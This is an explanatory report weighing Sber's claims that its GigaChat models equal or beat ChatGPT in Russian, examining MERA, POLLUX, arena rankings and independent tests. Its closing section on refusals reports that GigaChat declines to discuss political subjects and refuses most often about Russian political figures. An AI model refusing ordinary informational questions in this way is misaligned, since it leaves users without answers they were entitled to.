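# Sber's claims that GigaChat matches ChatGPT, and what independent tests found

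## GigaChat and the tests used to compare it

GigaChat is a family of large language models, programs that answer questions and write text, which Sber has developed since 2023. Sber, formerly Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank and the technology group that grew around it. People use GigaChat much as they use OpenAI's ChatGPT, through a website or a Telegram bot, and companies can connect their own software to it. Sber and its executives have repeatedly said that GigaChat equals or beats ChatGPT in Russian. Whether this is true depends largely on who compared them and how, so the tests need explaining before the scores.

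Engineers at SaluteDevices, a Moscow company in the Sber group, build GigaChat. In *GigaChat Family*, the GigaChat team (2025) argued for training its own model partly because most of the best open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are trained first on English or a mix of languages and adapted to Russian in a second round of training. The team instead trained GigaChat from scratch and built a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, to handle Cyrillic words more efficiently. Of the 4.4 trillion tokens of web text that the team collected for its open-weight model, about 64% were still English and 26% Russian.

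The other consideration is dependence on foreign suppliers. In a July 2026 statement, Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, promoted Russian-built open models as a way for developers and businesses to do without foreign ones (AI Alliance Russia, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, 2026).

The number in a GigaChat model's name indicates its generation, and Lite, Pro and MAX indicate versions of increasing strength. GigaChat 2 MAX, for example, is the strongest model of the second generation.

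- April 2023: Sber launches GigaChat.
- Late 2024: MAX joins the earlier Pro as the top version.
- March 2025: GigaChat 2, including Pro and MAX versions.
- 2026: GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and GigaChat 3.5.
- November 2026: GigaChat 4 and GigaChat 4 37B.

Sber presented the last two at the AI Journey conference, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Sergeeva (2026) reported in *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* that the flagship carries out complex tasks on its own for hours at a time, and that the 37B model lets customers run AI agents on limited hardware. ChatGPT has also changed over the same years, so a claim of parity means little until one knows which version of GigaChat was compared with which rival model.

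### Three ways of comparing models

The simplest way to compare models is a benchmark with fixed answers, in which every model gets the same questions and a program checks each reply against a key. Such a test can show whether a model understands a Russian question well enough to produce the right letter, word or number, but it shows very little about whether the model writes good Russian. MERA, the Russian-language benchmark that Sber has cited most prominently, left out tasks that call for free writing because they are hard to score reliably by program. In *MERA*, Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) wrote that the most reliable method for those tasks is for people to compare models' answers side by side.

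An arena ranks models using votes from many visitors. Each visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Tone, fluency and appearance affect the votes, as does whether a reply reads like something a Russian speaker would write. Arenas are weaker evidence of accuracy, since a voter who does not know the answer may well prefer a confident mistake. The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask. The GigaChat team listed among its models' limitations that it had tuned them to give long, attractive chat replies, which could plausibly win votes in an arena but would not help on a multiple-choice test.

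The third method is grading, in which experts or a second language model mark each answer against written criteria. POLLUX, a Russian benchmark that Sber researchers introduced in *Eye of Judgement* (2025), uses both kinds of grader on 2,100 prompts covering 35 types of task. The researchers break the marks down by task and by criterion, so a reader can see where a model's Russian falls short, which arena votes alone do not show. Experts are expensive, though, and language models can be biased judges. The researchers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tended to give higher marks to itself and closely related models. A judge from the GigaChat family could have the same bias.

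### How MERA works

MERA has changed over time. The version behind the GigaChat 2 results is v1.2.0, which the organisers adopted in September 2024. It has 15 tasks that count towards the ranking and eight more, with public answers, that do not. The 15 appear in MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025), the leaderboard page for that model, and they fall roughly into four groups:

| What the task calls for | Tasks |
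|---|---|
| Russian as a school subject | USE |
| Reading and inference | RWSD, RCB, PARus, MultiQ, ruTiE |
| General knowledge | CheGeKa, MaMuRAMu, ruOpenBookQA, ruWorldTree |
| Arithmetic, logic, algorithms and code | ruModAr, ruMultiAr, MathLogicQA, LCS, ruCodeEval |

USE stands for the Unified State Exam, which Russian pupils sit at the end of school. The task has 26 kinds of short question on spelling, grammar, punctuation, style and the meaning of texts, marked out of 34 points under the official guide. In an English example from Fenogenova and colleagues, the model has to name the redundant word, "mutually", in a sentence containing the words "you are brothers and therefore must mutually help each other". The designers left out the essay that pupils also write, because marking it takes an expert.

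RWSD is a set of 260 pronoun puzzles. In one, the model is given the phrase "A trinket from Pompeii that has survived the centuries" and must decide whether "that" refers to the trinket, which it does. The answer is yes for half of the puzzles and no for the rest, so a model that guesses will score around 50%. With so few puzzles, luck can easily move a score by three percentage points in either direction.

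Another task, ruModAr, tests arithmetic with redefined operators, and only its instruction is in Russian. The model gets five worked sums in which an arrow stands for an unstated operation, such as 102 + 435 → 538 and 860 + 270 → 1131, and must complete a sixth, 466 + 214. The rule is to add the two numbers and then add one, so the answer is 681.

Under the rules on MERA's website, developers test their own models by downloading the questions, running the model on them with the benchmark's published code, and uploading the answers. Experts have written several wordings of the instruction for each task, and every question comes with one already attached, so developers cannot pick the wording that suits their model. A script then marks the submission against answers that only the organisers and their experts hold. The score stays private unless the developers ask to publish it, in which case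 administrators and members of an expert council check the submission first.

Hiding the answers keeps a model from memorising them. But every entrant has the questions on its own machines, and only the rules stop it from training on them. This weakness in the design is not evidence that any particular entrant trained on the questions.

GigaChat 2 MAX went through this process in March 2025, when a team named GIGACHAT submitted it. MERA's organisers ask anyone who wants a public score to carefully describe the model's training and data, for reproducibility. Both fields are blank on MERA's page for the model. The team did supply a system prompt, an instruction sent with every question, instructing the model to output only the answer, without explanations, apologies or conversation. The rules allow this, and the organisers expect models to score higher when they run with their own prompt and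 chat format.

The benchmark's own team seems to have run the tests that put OpenAI's models on the leaderboard. AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance has released a new version* (2024) announced v1.2.0 with measurements of those models already included. An organiser running somebody else's model is not in quite the same position as a developer preparing its own, even with identical questions.

Some tasks have two or three metrics, such as the share of answers that match the key exactly and a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. To calculate the total, the organisers average the metrics within each task and then take the unweighted average of the 15 task scores. This method reproduces GigaChat 2 MAX's posted total of 0.67, compared with a human benchmark of 0.852.

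Each task therefore carries one fifteenth of the weight. A model that gains 15 percentage points on redefined arithmetic rises by one point overall, the same as if it had gained 15 on school Russian. The last row of the table accounts for a third of the total. A lead on MERA may be a lead in Russian, but the scores on the separate tasks are needed to tell.

On 1 September 2026 the organisers launched their newest leaderboard, MERA Text 2.0, with 12 new tests whose questions are also private. MERA (2026) explained that recent models had reached or passed the human score on several of the old tests, and that the gap between the strongest models had narrowed. The new version gives separate results for four categories, one of which covers Russian language and culture, including regional vocabulary, slang and songs. Within each category the organisers use a geometric mean instead of a plain average,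 so a single low score reduces the result more. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3.

### Who runs the tests, and what "independent" means

MERA belongs to AI Alliance Russia, an association of companies formed in 2019. TASS reported in *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* that Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, announced the plan for the alliance at that year's AI Journey conference. He named as members Sberbank, the search company Yandex, Mail.ru Group, the telecoms operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund. The alliance credits the benchmark to teams from Sber and MTS AI, working with the universities Skoltech and HSE.

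Sber is more heavily represented among the authors. Of the 20 people who signed the MERA paper, 16 gave SaluteDevices, which builds GigaChat, as their employer. At least two of them also contributed to the GigaChat paper. Alena Fenogenova, MERA's first author, coordinated the GigaChat research and worked on the model's evaluation, so she led the writing of the benchmark and also helped to measure Sber's model on it. Nikita Savushkin worked on GigaChat's training data. Sergei Markov, MERA's last-named author, is thanked in the GigaChat paper for his feedback and early contributions.

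The overlap continued in *MERA Code* (Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025), which presented an offshoot for programming tasks. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors were at SberAI, including Fenogenova.

Sber's rivals do take part in the Alliance. A Yandex director, Alexander Krainov, chairs its science council, according to Skoltech. T-Bank, a competing bank, built one of the four problem sets for a reasoning leaderboard described in MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026). Yandex and MTS have their own language models and would have good reason to complain if Sber broke the rules. Their involvement is decent protection against outright cheating, but it protects less well against a choice of tasks that happens to suit a model whose makers helped to choose them. None of the Alliance's founders is a foreign developer with a model to defend.

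POLLUX lacks even that check. All 11 of its authors worked at Sber, one of them also at HSE, and three had already worked on MERA.

Because the claims being tested are Sber's, a result counts as independent from here on only if nobody working for Sber wrote the tasks, ran GigaChat or marked its answers. GigaChat's own entry on MERA fails the first two conditions, and POLLUX fails at least the first. MERA's organisers call their benchmark independent, which is fair in the looser sense that no single company owns it.

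A score that fails them may still be right, but outsiders have to take more on trust. The GigaChat team itself conceded that nobody can independently replicate or verify the results of its proprietary models, because the training data are closed. MERA's organisers gave much the same reason for building a common test, saying that a developer using its own methods will announce that its model is the best. A comparison by Yandex would count as independent of Sber under this definition, though Yandex has a competing model to sell.

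## Sber's case that GigaChat equals or beats ChatGPT in Russian

Since GigaChat's launch on 24 April 2023 (The Moscow Times, 2023), Sber has claimed that it is better than ChatGPT in Russian. The news site www1.ru reported Sber's line that GigaChat "communicates more competently in Russian than ChatGPT". Tech Wire Asia's *Russia’s biggest bank unveils GigaChat, another rival to ChatGPT* reported the broader claim that GigaChat outdid foreign neural networks in general. The www1.ru report mentions no test, score or version of ChatGPT. Few people could have checked the claim, since Sber was admitting only invited testers and OpenAI was blocking users in Russia.

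Herman Gref instead argued at the time that GigaChat was "unique in its open architecture" compared with its foreign counterparts, in a statement carried by Russian Search News. Sber also promised to publish ruGPT-3.5, the language model inside the chatbot, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

That promise later made a rough check possible. *GigaChat Family*, a paper by the GigaChat team, reports a total MERA score of 0.213 for ruGPT-3.5 and 0.404 for Mistral 7B, a French model about half the size of ruGPT-3.5. The comparison is harsh on GigaChat, because testers in 2023 used a version that Sber had trained further, but the raw model was still a weak base from which to beat ChatGPT.

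Later in 2023, GigaChat took the Unified State Exam in social studies, supervised by an expert commission. It scored 67 points, according to HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat’s Erudition*, while the average candidate scored 56.4 and university applicants needed 45. This is a respectable result in Russian, but it compares GigaChat with school-leavers rather than with ChatGPT.

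### GigaChat MAX, late 2024

When Sber released GigaChat MAX in October 2024, it mostly compared the model with its own predecessors. www1.ru's *AI service now possesses higher quality expert knowledge in various fields* (2024) reported better answers in economics, law and medicine. But in a post translated into English as prog.world's *GigaChat MAX*, the developers claimed that the model's answers were more beautiful and informative than those of Russian and "most foreign analogues". They did not name these analogues, and added that MAX had not finished training.

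MERA does not measure beauty, so its scores cannot settle that claim. Sber submitted MAX on 24 October 2024, and MERA's *GigaChat Max* (2024) gives it a total score of 0.588. That is lower than the 0.642 scored on the same version of the benchmark by GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT.

Sber also reported about 80% for MAX on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, complained that Sber had avoided comparing MAX with leading American models and had picked open ones such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. He seems to have confused MAX with GigaChat-A3B, a small open-weight model whose size makes Gemma a fair comparison. The 20 billion parameters and 131,000-token memory he attributes to MAX match those of GigaChat-A3B in the GigaChat team's paper.

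### What Russian training does for the model

The best argument for Sber's claims is that a model trained on a lot of Russian should perform less poorly when a task moves from English to Russian. The GigaChat team ran the same models on MMLU in both languages and published the results, so readers can check this.

| Model | MMLU in English | MMLU in Russian | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 64.8% | 59.8% | 5.0 |
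| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 71.0% | 63.2% | 7.8 |
| T-lite (T-Bank) | 71.8% | 62.6% | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 68.2% | 56.9% | 11.3 |

GigaChat loses the least. It does even better on RUBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian, where it scores 67.5% against 58.3% for T-lite, 48.4% for Llama and 37.3% for Qwen. These results are what one would expect if the Russian training worked.

But Qwen's MMLU score drops more and is still higher than GigaChat's in Russian, because it started higher. The main problem with the argument from Russian training is that a foreign model can be clumsier in Russian and still give more right answers if its general ability is sufficiently greater. Whether GigaChat beats ChatGPT therefore depends on their general ability as well as on how much Russian each was trained on.

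The other reason is the tokenizer. In the team's measurements, the best version of GigaChat's tokenizer fits about 4.18 characters of Russian into each token, against 3.40 for GPT-4o and 2.04 for the older GPT-4. A Russian text of 10,000 characters would take roughly 2,400 tokens in GigaChat, 2,900 in GPT-4o and 4,900 in GPT-4. Models write one token at a time and can hold a limited number of them, so GigaChat can write Russian in fewer steps and fit more of it within the same token limit. This gives it an advantage in cost and speed but does not make its answers better. OpenAI also closed much of the gap in tokenizer efficiency when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

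### "First among AI models"

Sber made its boldest claim in March 2025, with GigaChat 2 MAX. In a release carried on 13 March in IANS's *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*, Sber claimed that the model ranked "first among AI models" on MERA and outperformed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 "across multiple metrics". Andrey Belevtsev, who heads technology development at Sberbank, said the model was "at the level of the world's best solutions" and outperformed most of them on Russian-language tasks, according to DT Next's *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*.

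The GigaChat team published the following MERA scores later that year, in its own paper.

| | Total | USE (school Russian) | RWSD (pronouns) | ruModAr (arithmetic) | MaMuRAMu (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 0.852 | 0.701 | 0.835 | 0.942 | 0.796 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.718 | 0.882 |
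| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.433 | 0.627 | 0.707 | 0.868 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.963 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.729 | 0.874 |

Three foreign models have higher totals than GigaChat 2 MAX, and MERA listed it in seventh place. The words "among AI models" exclude the human benchmark, but removing that benchmark only moves GigaChat from fifth to fourth in this table. www1.ru's *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (2025), which credits the bank's press service, makes the softer claim that the model holds "a leading position" on MERA. That is defensible, since GigaChat is 0.012 behind the top model.

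The stronger version of the claim might have been true when Sber made it. Sber submitted the model on 12 March, the day before the release, and MERA rankings change as new models are added. If the three models above GigaChat 2 MAX were added later, it could have been first on the day of the release. However, the release also cites MERA data for the lead over DeepSeek-V3. If MERA already had DeepSeek's result, and it was the 0.677 in the table, Sber's model was not first.

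The claim to lead "across multiple metrics" is better supported. GigaChat 2 MAX beats both DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o on the same three of the four tasks shown. On school Russian it beats every other model in the table by at least 4.5 percentage points, which is Sber's best single piece of evidence. Belevtsev's "most of them" is true only if it includes weaker foreign models such as Llama 3.1 405B (0.590) and Qwen 2.5 72B (0.601), as well as the four foreign models above. The engineers were more careful than the press office and described their MERA results as "near-state-of-the-art".

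Sber also mentioned MMLU in its release, saying that the new models matched or surpassed the world's best in Russian and English. GigaChat 2 MAX scores 86.0% in English and 80.5% in Russian in the paper, but the foreign models in that comparison are the small Qwen and Llama models from the table before last, so beating them isn't evidence of how GigaChat compares with ChatGPT.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the top-ranked model, Claude, discussed the same paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 417*. He put GigaChat 2 MAX sixth on MERA and found the score believable because he would expect the models above it to be better. He may have counted sixth rather than seventh because the leaderboard gives the human benchmark its own place, or because the two counts come from different days.

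He was more suspicious of the coding results. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the score rose from 0.378 for the open-weight GigaChat-A3B to 0.871 for GigaChat 2 MAX, which he called an improbably big jump. The suspicion looks overdone, because 0.871 is unremarkable for a large model. Even the small Qwen 2.5 scored 0.854 in the same table, while GigaChat-A3B, which uses only 3.3 billion of its parameters at a time, was unusually poor at code. MERA's own team ran GigaChat 2 MAX on coding tasks in July 2025, and on ruCodeEval it solved 53.7% of problems at the first attempt, slightly more than the 50.5% in Sber's submission. However, Sber's submission scored only 0.502 on ruHumanEval, the Russian counterpart of HumanEval, which leaves some room for doubt. The Russian version may be harder, or the much-copied English problems may have been in the model's training data.

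### Where the lead over GPT-4o comes from

GigaChat 2 MAX beat GPT-4o on MERA when people were still using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, although OpenAI had already released stronger models, including the reasoning model o1. This is the closest Sber came to proving its original claim, but how well the result supports that claim depends on the size and origin of the lead.

The totals differ by 0.670 − 0.642 = 0.028. Because the total is an average over 15 tasks, the task scores must differ by 15 × 0.028 = 0.42 when added up. Three tasks more than account for that:

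- ruModAr: 0.963 − 0.729 = 0.234
- RWSD: 0.642 − 0.496 = 0.146
- USE: 0.581 − 0.457 = 0.124

They total 0.504, so GPT-4o led by about 0.084 combined on the other twelve tasks, an average of 0.7 percentage points per task.

The largest contribution comes from ruModAr, an arithmetic task with instructions in Russian. GigaChat models are unusually good at it. The small open-weight model scores 0.853 on this task, higher than GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, though its total score is just 0.512. Since a model can do well on ruModAr while doing badly on most of the rest of the benchmark, a high score on it is poor evidence of the model's ability in Russian.

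RWSD does at least test understanding of Russian sentences, but the results are strange. GPT-4o scores 0.496, about what random guessing would get on these yes-or-no puzzles, while Qwen 1.5 7B, a far weaker model overall, scores 0.558. The basic GigaChat 2 scores 0.369, so far below chance that ignorance of Russian alone is hard to accept as the explanation. Something else seems to affect the scores, perhaps the wording of the question or the required answer format. It would be rash to read much into GigaChat's lead of 38 puzzles out of 260.

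That leaves USE, which tests school Russian directly. GigaChat's win there is large and relevant, but USE is only one of 15 tasks. Without ruModAr and RWSD, GigaChat's average lead over GPT-4o across the other 13 tasks shrinks from 0.028 to about 0.003, which is a tie.

Sber overtook GPT-4o mostly by improving GigaChat at tasks that have little to do with Russian. Between October 2024 and March 2025, its flagship model's score rose from 0.588 to 0.670. About 65% of that gain came from the five tasks on arithmetic, logic, algorithms and code, with the average on ruCodeEval alone rising from 0.09 to 0.55. School Russian improved from 0.393 to 0.581 but contributed only about 15% of the gain. The score on the pronoun puzzles fell slightly.

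### DeepSeek replaces ChatGPT

After March 2025 Sber increasingly compared its models with Chinese ones. In late 2025 it announced GigaChat Ultra Preview, a much larger model, and said that it surpassed DeepSeek V3.1 on Russian and again ranked first on MERA, according to Mid-East.Info. The finished GigaChat 3.1 Ultra followed in March 2026. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives it a total score of 0.712, well above the 0.642 of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and 0.686 on school Russian, close to the human score of 0.701. But other developers' models had also improved, and GigaChat's total placed it 22nd. It ranked ninth on school Russian, 45th on the pronoun puzzles and 70th on MultiQ, which tests reading.

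Sber's model card for the next version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has one foreign comparator, DeepSeek V3.2. The results are mixed:

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MERA Text | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| RUBQ (facts, in Russian) | 81.01 | 78.33 |
| POLLUX (graded writing, in Russian) | 65.21 | 65.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 75.68 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.6 | 44.8 |
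| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 13.48 | 29.21 |

GigaChat scores higher on MERA and on Russian facts, and lower on general knowledge and software. POLLUX is the most interesting row because it comes closest to measuring how well a model writes Russian, and because Sber's own researchers built it. On POLLUX, the Chinese model ties GigaChat or scores slightly higher.

GigaChat's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 on MERA is uncertain. The older DeepSeek V3 scored 67.7 on the same scale in the GigaChat team's 2025 paper, six points higher than Sber's figure for V3.2. V3.2 may really be worse at these tasks, or whoever ran it may have used a different prompt or setting. A six-point difference from that source would be enough to eliminate GigaChat's lead. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra also scored lower on MERA than its predecessor, while its POLLUX score rose from 37.75 to 65.21.

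An OpenAI model reappeared as a point of comparison in September 2026, at least in the press. The headline of Dexter (2026), *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini. Both models dated from the first half of 2025, so even beating them would have been weak evidence that GigaChat matched the ChatGPT of autumn 2026.

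Sber has a decent commercial reason for changing the rival it compares GigaChat with. It now gives away the weights of its large models, and a Russian company that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot download ChatGPT, so it will choose between GigaChat and something like DeepSeek or Qwen. Sber is making the right comparison for that customer, but it no longer bears on the claim Sber made in 2023.

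### GigaChat 4

With GigaChat 4, in November 2026, Sber shifted its emphasis from Russian to agents, meaning models that carry out a job in many steps using software tools. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, describes a model that can complete more than a hundred steps unattended and takes in up to a million tokens at once. In Sber's demonstrations it built and put online a simulated operating system from one prompt, and ported a Mario game to the Mac from the cartridge file, without the source code. Demonstrations like these show what a model managed at least once. They do not show how often it fails, and for that one needs the benchmark results, all of them from Sber:

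- In Russian dialogue, GigaChat 4 scores 86 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scores 82.
- On SWE-bench Verified it scores 80.89%. The model has to repair real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check the repair.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scores 71.26%. The tasks here are jobs such as configuring a system or processing data by typing commands.
- On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields, it scores 23.91%, against 43.42% for DeepSeek 4.1.

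Sber's reported scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified have risen quickly in 2026, from 8.6% for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to 42.6% for 3.5 Ultra and now 80.89%. Results on both software tests depend partly on the program that connects the model to its tools, so some of the rise may come from improvements to that program. Those improvements are unlikely to explain all of such a large gain, and if outsiders can reproduce it, GigaChat 4 is far more useful than any model Sber had at the start of the year.

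On HLE, however, which tests difficult expert knowledge, GigaChat 4 is well behind even DeepSeek 4.1, the open-weight rival that Sber chose to name. DeepSeek gets almost twice as many questions right. GigaChat 4's four-point lead in Russian dialogue is the closest result to the April 2023 claim, but that lead is over Qwen. Sber's published comparisons for GigaChat 4 cover Chinese and Mistral models but no current version of ChatGPT.

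## What people outside Sber found

Outside comparisons of GigaChat and ChatGPT have mostly favored ChatGPT, even in Russian. Researchers at a Moscow university found that an OpenAI model did better on thousands of professional questions, and Russian bloggers preferred ChatGPT overall. In 2026, a newspaper's testers reported that GigaChat got basic tasks wrong. Dubow argued in a January 2025 opinion article that Russian models were behind in Russian and that the gap was growing. If he is right, the main reason left for Russian speakers to choose GigaChat is independence from foreign suppliers.

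Much of this evidence is weak, because several critics ran no tests themselves and some others tested GigaChat without saying which version they used.

### Arena rankings

LLM Arena is a crowdsourcing site for comparing models in Russian. In March 2025 Business Insider reported that GigaChat MAX ranked low there and was "unremarkable", according to a summary of the article, Best of AI's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025). The summary does not give the model's rank or the number of votes, so it is hard to know how low it ranked. Sber's researchers used LLM Arena and two other rankings to pick the seven best models in Russian for their POLLUX benchmark, and GigaChat was one of them. Both accounts could be true if GigaChat was near the bottom of a strong group. The article came out a week before GigaChat 2 MAX, so it does not cover that version or later ones.

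Arena, the larger international site, does not seem to have ranked GigaChat. The prediction-market question *Will a Russian-developed LLM reach the top 100 on LMSYS Chatbot Arena* states that Arena's leaderboard had 256 models in October 2025, none of them Russian. By 22 November 2026, Arena's Russian-language leaderboard covered 391 models and 1,006,195 votes (Arena, 2026). GigaChat is not among the roughly 300 models it names.

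Nobody entered GigaChat on that leaderboard, so its absence doesn't show that it is worse than ChatGPT. But Sber lacks a high ranking there, which would be about the best evidence it could have for its claim.

The board also shows that a comparison with GPT-4o depends heavily on the version. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o is now 245th in Russian, in the lower half of the board, while the late March 2025 version is 87th. Sber's announcement that GigaChat 2 MAX had outperformed GPT-4o came two weeks before the later version appeared.

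### Bloggers and journalists

In a June 2024 article for The Moscow Times, Dubow wrote that a year earlier Russian tech bloggers had preferred GPT-3 overall but had praised GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alice for keeping up longer conversations in Russian. That September, *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024), also in The Moscow Times, reported that bloggers "overwhelmingly prefer" ChatGPT, though GigaChat seemed to do better in longer Russian conversations. Neither article gives the number of prompts or the exact versions. If both rely on the same bloggers, the comparisons date from about 2023, when GigaChat was new.

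The exception for long conversations deserves some weight, because here people who generally preferred ChatGPT partly agreed with Sber's original claim.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (July 2026) described a more recent test of the main Russian models by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper founded by exiled Russian journalists, which found that GigaChat could not solve "rather basic tasks". This result is harder to use because the report omits what the tasks were, how many there were and which version of GigaChat was tested. It also gives no ChatGPT result for comparison, and even strong models sometimes fail easy tasks. Novaya Gazeta Europe also concluded that GigaChat was the only one of five Russian models not built on Alibaba's Qwen.

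### Exams and professional questions at HSE

HSE University in Moscow has tested GigaChat at least twice. In the first test, GigaChat took the 2023 social studies exam and scored higher than the average candidate. According to HSE University, one of its experts marked the answers and a commission from its Institute of Education then checked them, independently of Sber's engineers. Sber vice president Denis Filippov presented the result at that year's AI Journey conference.

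The marking looks sound, but even the comparison with school-leavers is inexact, because GigaChat answered tasks published for the 2024 exam, while the average comes from pupils who sat the 2023 exam.

The second test, unlike the exam, included an OpenAI model. *The Evaluation of GenAI Capabilities to Implement Professional Tasks* (Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia, 2024) compared GigaChat Pro with GPT-4 on 13,225 questions in economics, law and education. Academics wrote the questions, and a testing specialist and three other experts checked each one. The questions were sorted by difficulty and by whether they required remembering a theory, understanding how it relates to a case, or applying it. These are three of the levels in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to classify questions.

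| Share of correct answers | GigaChat | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Pro and GPT-4, answering directly | 38% | 46% |
| GigaChat Pro and GPT-4, reasoning step by step first | 34% | 45% |
| GigaChat MAX and "GPT-4o1", answering directly | 49% | 51% |

An eight-point gap over that many questions is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 also led by 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points in all nine groups of questions. Each group combined one of three difficulty levels with one of three levels of the taxonomy.

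Oddly, the paper concluded that GPT-4 "did not create a serious competition for the GigaChat Pro model". This seems to be a point about size, since the paper puts GPT-4 at almost 2 trillion parameters and GigaChat Pro at 40 billion. Getting that close with a far smaller model is good engineering, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct answer about Russian law.

The last row of the table is the best outside result for GigaChat. Sber released MAX while the authors were writing, so they repeated their test with MAX against a model they call "GPT-4o1", presumably OpenAI's o1. MAX came within two points of it. They described this second round as less statistically rigorous than the first and didn't say how many questions it used, so I take the result only as a sign that MAX had closed most of the gap.

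HSE's academics wrote the test, but they thanked six people at SberDevices, a Sber company, for the opportunity to carry it out. The six included Filippov and Valeria Zanina, an author of POLLUX. The study therefore may not meet the strict definition of independence, depending on who ran GigaChat. Any influence from Sber would presumably have favoured GigaChat, which makes GPT-4's lead in the first round easier to believe.

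### Experts hired by Sber

The most detailed evidence on both sides comes from POLLUX, a test by Sber's researchers. It is not independent, but they paid outside experts to write the prompts and mark the answers. *Eye of Judgement*, published in May 2025, reports marks on a scale of 0 to 2 for GigaChat MAX and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on all 2,100 prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,300 of them.

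| Type of task | GigaChat MAX | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 1.502 | 1.366 | 1.458 |
| Scientific text | 1.474 | 1.384 | 1.431 |
| Journalistic text | 1.492 | 1.439 | 1.530 |
| Literary text | 1.250 | 1.174 | 1.413 |
| Translation between English and Russian | 1.256 | 1.345 | 1.433 |
| Fact-checking | 1.671 | 1.765 | – |
| Writing code | 1.446 | 1.581 | – |
| Science and maths exercises | 1.316 | 1.445 | – |
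| Average over tasks attempted | 1.464 | 1.479 | 1.542 |

GigaChat beat GPT-4o at all four kinds of original writing. This would be expected if training on Russian improves a model's Russian prose, and it supports Sber's original claim better than arithmetic on MERA does. GPT-4o won all the technical and question-answering tasks. Over the 35 types of task, GPT-4o led on 24 and GigaChat on 11, though their averages are so close that the result could fairly be called a tie.

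Claude scored higher than GigaChat on 22 of the 26 types of task that both attempted, including literary and journalistic writing. So at the end of 2024, GigaChat could write Russian about as well as the model behind ChatGPT, or somewhat better, but Claude, another American model, was ahead of both.

### How accurate the critics are

In 2024, Dubow placed GigaChat below two Chinese models "by inference". He wrote that Sber's newest version had performed on a par with GPT-3.5 on a set of Russian questions, and GPT-3.5 was below both Chinese models in the arena's Russian ranking. He also noted that voters preferred GPT-4o's Russian answers to its predecessor's 81% of the time.

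This was a reasonable guess without votes on GigaChat itself. But two models with the same test score can write very differently, and a model trained on more Russian might well win more votes than its score suggests. The same article also says that Russian chatbots had until recently outperformed their competitors in Russian, which is more than the bloggers' comparisons support.

His 2025 article contains plainer mistakes. It calls MMLU a maths benchmark and says GigaChat MAX has 20 billion parameters, far below the 70 to 100 billion that researchers at Ghent University estimated. It also repeats a claim from Sber's technical blog that Qwen is "nearly unusable" in Russian, which is hard to reconcile with the small Qwen model scoring higher than Sber's on the Russian MMLU.

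None of this refutes his main point, that American models had reached 80% on MMLU more than a year before MAX did. In the POLLUX results, his broader claim that Russian models trail American ones on Russian-language tasks holds for Claude but is too strong for GPT-4o, at least on writing tasks.

### Refusals

Refusing to answer can also count against a chatbot in a comparison. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article for the independent Russian outlet The Bell, Mironenko wrote that Russian chatbots cannot discuss subjects such as the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Vladimir Putin. He wrote that Sber uses a separate censorship model so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable". He reported no test, and "simply unusable" is an exaggeration, because GigaChat can still help with tasks such as writing an official letter.

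In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the Ghent researchers Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured how often 14 models refused when asked to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. A preview version of GigaChat MAX refused most often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Yandex's model did the same. GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

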